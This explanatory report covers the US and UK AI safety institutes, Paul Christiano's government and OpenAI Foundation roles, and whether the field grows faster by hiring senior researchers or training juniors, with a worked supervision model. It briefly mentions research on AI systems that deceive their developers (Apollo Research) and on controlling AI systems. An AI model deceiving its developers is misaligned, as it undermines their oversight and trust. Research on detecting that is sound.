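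The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the appointment on 16 April 2024 along with four others. Raimondo called the new leaders the best in their fields. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, welcomed them and said they would help establish the "measurement science" for safe AI. She was unlikely to criticise her own department's appointments in public, but her choice of words suggests she knew what NIST's scientists wanted to hear.

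### A new team and an old agency

The UK had already appointed Christiano to the taskforce's advisory board in September 2023 without any comparable dispute. An adviser has much less power than a head of AI safety, but the setting probably mattered too. The taskforce called itself a "start-up inside government" and began with a single AI researcher. It had no established scientific staff who might feel that ministers were imposing an outsider on them.

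NIST's scientists develop standards that other people rely on, and the agency's stated strengths include "rigorous traceability", the ability to follow a measurement back to an accepted reference. No such reference existed for the dangerous capabilities of a general-purpose AI model. Kaushik said that NIST's work had always been methodical and well grounded, and that the agency was in "uncharted territory" trying to evaluate hypothetical risks.

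The British team faced the same scientific problem. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the UK institute in 2023 because he thought the field was full of wild speculation and dubious studies and needed hard data. NIST's scientists reportedly feared something similar, but LeCun saw a government institute as part of the answer. The lack of a revolt in London doesn't show that the UK's early tests were more rigorous. The UK team was new and had fewer people in a position to object, which is partly why it could move faster.

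### Christiano's work and his move to OpenAI's board

Little public detail exists about what Christiano personally did in government. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, he was supposed to test models himself and advise on how to conduct such tests and reduce the risks. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki, records that the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the UK. The institute had hired him for this kind of work, but the wiki does not specify his part in it.

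He stayed after Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. NIST still listed him as head of AI safety that November, but under the institute's old name, so the listing may have been out of date. The OpenAI Foundation, a better source, described him in September 2026 as a senior technical adviser at the centre, with experience in government under two administrations.

A few months after the change of name, NIST (2025) reported that the centre's staff had worked with the UK institute to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had described improvements they made as a result. Chris Fall became the centre's director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, his resignation was the centre's second change of leadership in three months, and the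 director of NIST was to take over temporarily.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, described Christiano's government role when it announced his appointment to its board. He also joined its safety and security committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation said that, as an adviser to the centre, he would take no part in any matter involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of an AI model, including other companies' models. Evaluating models was the main job the US institute had given him in 2024. The foundation described his government role in the present tense, and it would not have needed to explain how he would handle the conflict of interest if he no longer worked for the government. However, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said that he "served" as an adviser to the centre, which could suggest that he had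 left.

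## Whether hiring senior people scales better than training juniors

Commentators have held up the UK institute as a model for other countries, but seldom because it hired senior researchers. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, told The New York Times that the institute had become a template for others, but she was talking about governments catching up with the technology, not about whom they should recruit. Shen had helped organise a visit to Australia by Jade Leung, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year.

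Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race by nurturing talent* (2025) comes closest to praising the hiring. The think tank wrote that Westminster was attracting leading AI thinkers and called the institute the "gold standard" of governance institutes. It was equally positive about the steady stream of AI graduates from British universities, so its praise doesn't show whether hiring senior people or training juniors matters more.

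More material is available on the wider question of how a young research field should grow. Some people think AI safety mainly lacks senior researchers, and others think the best investment is bringing in new people. Nearly everyone who has written about this runs, funds or recruits for an organisation with something to gain.

### Too few supervisors

MATS is a nonprofit programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They told him that many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, and extra money doesn't change that.

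Organisations therefore became extremely selective. They could not spare the time to train people, so they looked for researchers who could already work alone. They also relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted, because a bad hire would use up supervision time they couldn't replace. Even an organisation that could afford another salary might turn away a promising newcomer.

Managers also thought AI tools were making life harder for beginners. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI, whereas juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

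Teichman's report summarises impressions from organisations that MATS chose, and he did not try to measure the shortage. MATS also has a stake, since it trains juniors and depends on donations. The shortage of supervisors is a little more believable because it is awkward for such a programme to report, but MATS Research also concluded that fellowships like its own play a crucial part in hiring.

There do seem to be many juniors. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the subject, research fellowships should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, although many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The reviewer agreed that senior researchers were scarce, but relied partly on Teichman's interviews, so this is not independent confirmation.

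In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Geoffrey Irving said the UK institute also found it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior ones. The juniors were very good but sometimes needed advice from more experienced people, so he thought a senior researcher who joined would be "a big unlock".

He also argued that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments. The companies already employ a lot of them, so he reasoned that one more adds less there than in a government or a nonprofit. This goes further than his earlier argument about a shortage of people close to policy, because he now thinks many company researchers are wrong to stay.

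Irving said that officials in other countries sometimes listen only to other governments. He said these officials took work by METR or Apollo Research, nonprofits that test AI models, more seriously when the UK institute presented it together with its own research.

However, additional hires bring diminishing returns in government too. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff in London, so the argument is probably stronger for a smaller institute than for the UK's next hire. Irving was also not neutral, since he had spent two years encouraging people to make this move.

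### The case for bringing people in

Capacity building means bringing people into a field and training them, rather than doing its research. Asya Bergal, who funds this work at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues for it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). If a researcher takes a little time away from research to persuade an equally talented friend to take up research for life, the researcher almost doubles what they achieve over a career. This is the "multiplier effect", and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* relies on the same idea, that an hour spent bringing people in may lead to many hours of direct work.

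Bergal acknowledges that the argument depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easy it is to change someone's career. It also depends on what happens to the friend afterwards. If the friend spends two years failing to find a supervisor, the multiplier is much smaller. The MATS interviews are relevant to this question, but the survey Bergal uses as evidence doesn't help much with it.

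In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. It asked for the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Of the 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, and respondents may have had its grantees in mind because they knew who was running the survey. Bergal acknowledges both problems. The survey was also aimed at people who were already in this work or likely to enter it, so it provides little information about those who attended a university group and then went into another field, such as banking.

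The survey also mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal warns against treating it as current. Only six respondents, or 2%, named MATS, which was then very new. The survey is therefore better evidence that student groups and career advice can attract people than that a training programme can turn them into researchers.

Bergal has a large stake in this argument, because the capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and its grantees include MATS and 80,000 Hours. But Coefficient Giving funds both sides, since it also supports Resolution, Irving's new organisation, which plans to hire experienced people.

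Marius Hobbhahn is the best individual example in favour of training juniors. He paused a PhD in machine learning to join MATS in early 2023 and decided that AI systems that deceive their developers were the biggest problem. He noticed that nobody was building evaluations for it, so he founded Apollo Research to do so. "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS," he told Bergal, because the programme gave him time to develop a research agenda and find his first colleagues.

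Hobbhahn was a fairly advanced junior who had studied for years and done some safety research on a grant. He credits his MATS mentor, Evan Hubinger, with encouraging him to start Apollo. So starting Apollo also took some of a senior researcher's time, and MATS could not have run without mentors like Hubinger.

Other MATS graduates have done well. By MATS's own figures, cited in the review of talent constraints, 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field. MATS picks its participants very carefully, so some of them would have succeeded anyway. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz counts 446 alumni. They include Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, the start-up that joined with Irving's colleagues to form Resolution. Labenz has donated to MATS and takes its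 sponsorship, but the list of alumni is easy to check.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, is less certain than Bergal. He told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done, and that it was "very unclear" which was better. He thought MATS looked at least competitive, and that anyone who had advised against working there in its early days had been badly wrong. Shlegeris was comparing a training programme with a research organisation, which is not quite the same as comparing juniors with seniors, and Redwood has taken on interns through MATS.

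Bergal thinks many recent hires at larger organisations, including the UK institute, could start capacity-building organisations or join them early, and would do more good there. Bergal admits this is an intuition, and Shlegeris did not know how many of the hires would be capable of it.

### A model of supervision

If S senior researchers can each supervise k juniors well, the field has S × k useful places for juniors. In a hypothetical field with four seniors who can each supervise five juniors, there would be 20 places.

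Suppose all 20 places for juniors are full and ten more juniors arrive this year looking for work. Hiring one more senior creates five places, so 25 juniors do useful research and five wait. If the field trains ten extra juniors instead, 20 do useful research and 20 wait. Hiring the senior is clearly better in the first year.

Over a longer period, some juniors become seniors and can supervise others. Suppose one in ten supervised juniors becomes a senior each year, unsupervised juniors make no progress, and ten new juniors arrive each year under either policy. Each year, the hiring policy also adds one senior from outside the field, while the training policy adds ten more juniors. The table gives the results to the nearest whole person.

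| Year | Hiring: seniors | Hiring: juniors at work | Training: seniors | Training: juniors at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 38 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 13 | 44 | 9 | 45 |
| 4 | 19 | 49 | 14 | 68 |
| 5 | 25 | 54 | 20 | 101 |

The hiring policy is ahead for two years, but by the fifth year the training policy has almost twice as many juniors at work. By then the hiring policy is limited by a shortage of juniors rather than supervisors. Its 25 seniors could supervise about 123 juniors but have only 54, while the 20 seniors under the training policy are supervising as many as they can.

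The result depends heavily on how fast juniors become seniors. If only one in fifty becomes a senior each year, hiring stays ahead every year and ends with about 60 juniors at work, compared with 29. The result also depends on how many juniors were coming anyway. If 30 arrive each year instead of ten, and one in ten becomes a senior as before, hiring is again ahead every year and ends with about 146 at work, compared with 101, because extra juniors add little to a field that already has plenty.

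AI safety looks more like the version with 30 arrivals. Fellowships are producing thousands of graduates, and Irving found strong juniors easy to hire. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

The speed of promotion is harder to estimate. Hobbhahn went from trainee to chief executive very quickly, and Xander Davies was leading the UK institute's red team at 25, but people tell these stories because they are unusual. If promotion is usually slow, the case for hiring senior people is even stronger.

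Comparing one senior with ten juniors is also biased toward training if the juniors are salaried. At the UK institute, ten level 3 researchers would cost at least £650,000 a year, more than four times the usual £145,000 ceiling for senior technical staff. A short fellowship is much cheaper than a job, but its graduates still need supervisors when it ends.

There may be cheaper ways to create places for juniors than hiring a famous scientist. If each of the four seniors could supervise six juniors instead of five, the field would have 24 places, almost as many as the 25 it would have with a fifth senior. A good research manager might make that possible, and the review of talent constraints points out that research managers don't need to be great researchers. However, they are also hard to find.

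Automation could change how hiring senior people compares with training juniors. One reader of Bergal's post predicted that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Another commenter replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, and others thought that much of their value would lie outside research. Irving seems to be planning for a field that relies more on AI. He described the UK institute's alignment team as a bet on field building and Resolution as "pivoting more to the machines", although Resolution will still employ plenty of people. If AI systems take over most junior work, how many AI systems a senior can direct will matter much more than how many juniors they can supervise.

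### Moving people between employers

In the model, the new senior researcher comes from outside the field, whereas Irving and Leung already worked in it. If a senior researcher who supervises five juniors at DeepMind moves to a government institute and supervises five there, DeepMind loses as many places for juniors as the institute gains.

Irving answers that the company will "pick up the slack" to some degree. He thinks researchers give too much weight to being the only person pursuing a particular agenda, and should see themselves as safety researchers who know enough to advise a government on many issues. He accepts that it would probably be bad if all the companies' safety researchers left together. His advice is for the next few people deciding whether to leave, and he put the same limit on his earlier argument for joining the institute.

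I would expect this to hold better for research than for supervision.

A company with a large safety team can ask someone else to run an experiment, but it can't quickly replace a person who sets the direction for five others. The reply works best where the company has senior people to spare, and some probably do. MATS Research found that headcount limits stopped a few larger organisations from growing even though they clearly had the capacity. A senior researcher who supervises two juniors at such a company and would supervise five at an institute adds three places for juniors to the field by changing jobs.

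That only happens if the senior researcher supervises people in the new job. Irving spent most of his time advising research teams across the institute. This may have helped more juniors than direct supervision would have, but given each of them less attention.

Governments could avoid taking supervisors from companies by recruiting experienced people from other fields. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends seeking out promising people in mid-career instead of waiting for them to apply. Its example is Praxis, an event whose organisers used competition results to find champion debaters, invited them to two days of talks on AI safety, and helped those interested with applications. Even experienced people may need supervision at first in a new field, so this route adds senior people more slowly than the model assumes.

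### Funding academics in their universities

A professor already has students, colleagues and a research agenda, and a grant can shift some of their work towards AI safety without anyone changing jobs. People in the field have wanted this for a long time. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, an older set of conversations, someone involved in a Cambridge course on AI safety rated encouraging more professors to enter the field as "High value, but extremely difficult".

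Part of the difficulty is that universities lack computing power and access to the best models. David Krueger, who spent six months with the UK taskforce and is now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. Transformer notes that access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

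The UK institute tried to address some of this through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing credits and advice from the institute's alignment team. DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud computing credits was available. In the institute's call for applications, the organisers said they wanted researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before".

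The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Funding totalled £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 a project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, so companies whose models the institute tests are helping to pay for its grants.

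The projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Economics professors Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what its designers should make it forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which they hope will let developers steer models towards safer behaviour.

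Economists like Bergemann and Morris are the clearest examples of senior people added to the field. If each could supervise five juniors on alignment, they would create ten places without taking anyone from a company or institute. But a single grant is unlikely to pay for that much of two professors' time. Other grants added less to the field. One went to LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, which was already working on safe AI.

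The shortage of supervisors still partly limits this route. Academics who are new to alignment need someone to tell them which problems matter and what others have already tried. The institute offered its own experts to advise them, but several of those experts have since left with Irving.

The funding is also not certain to continue. When the institute announced the awards, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This is a problem for a professor who wants to take on a PhD student in alignment, because the student will need several years of funding.
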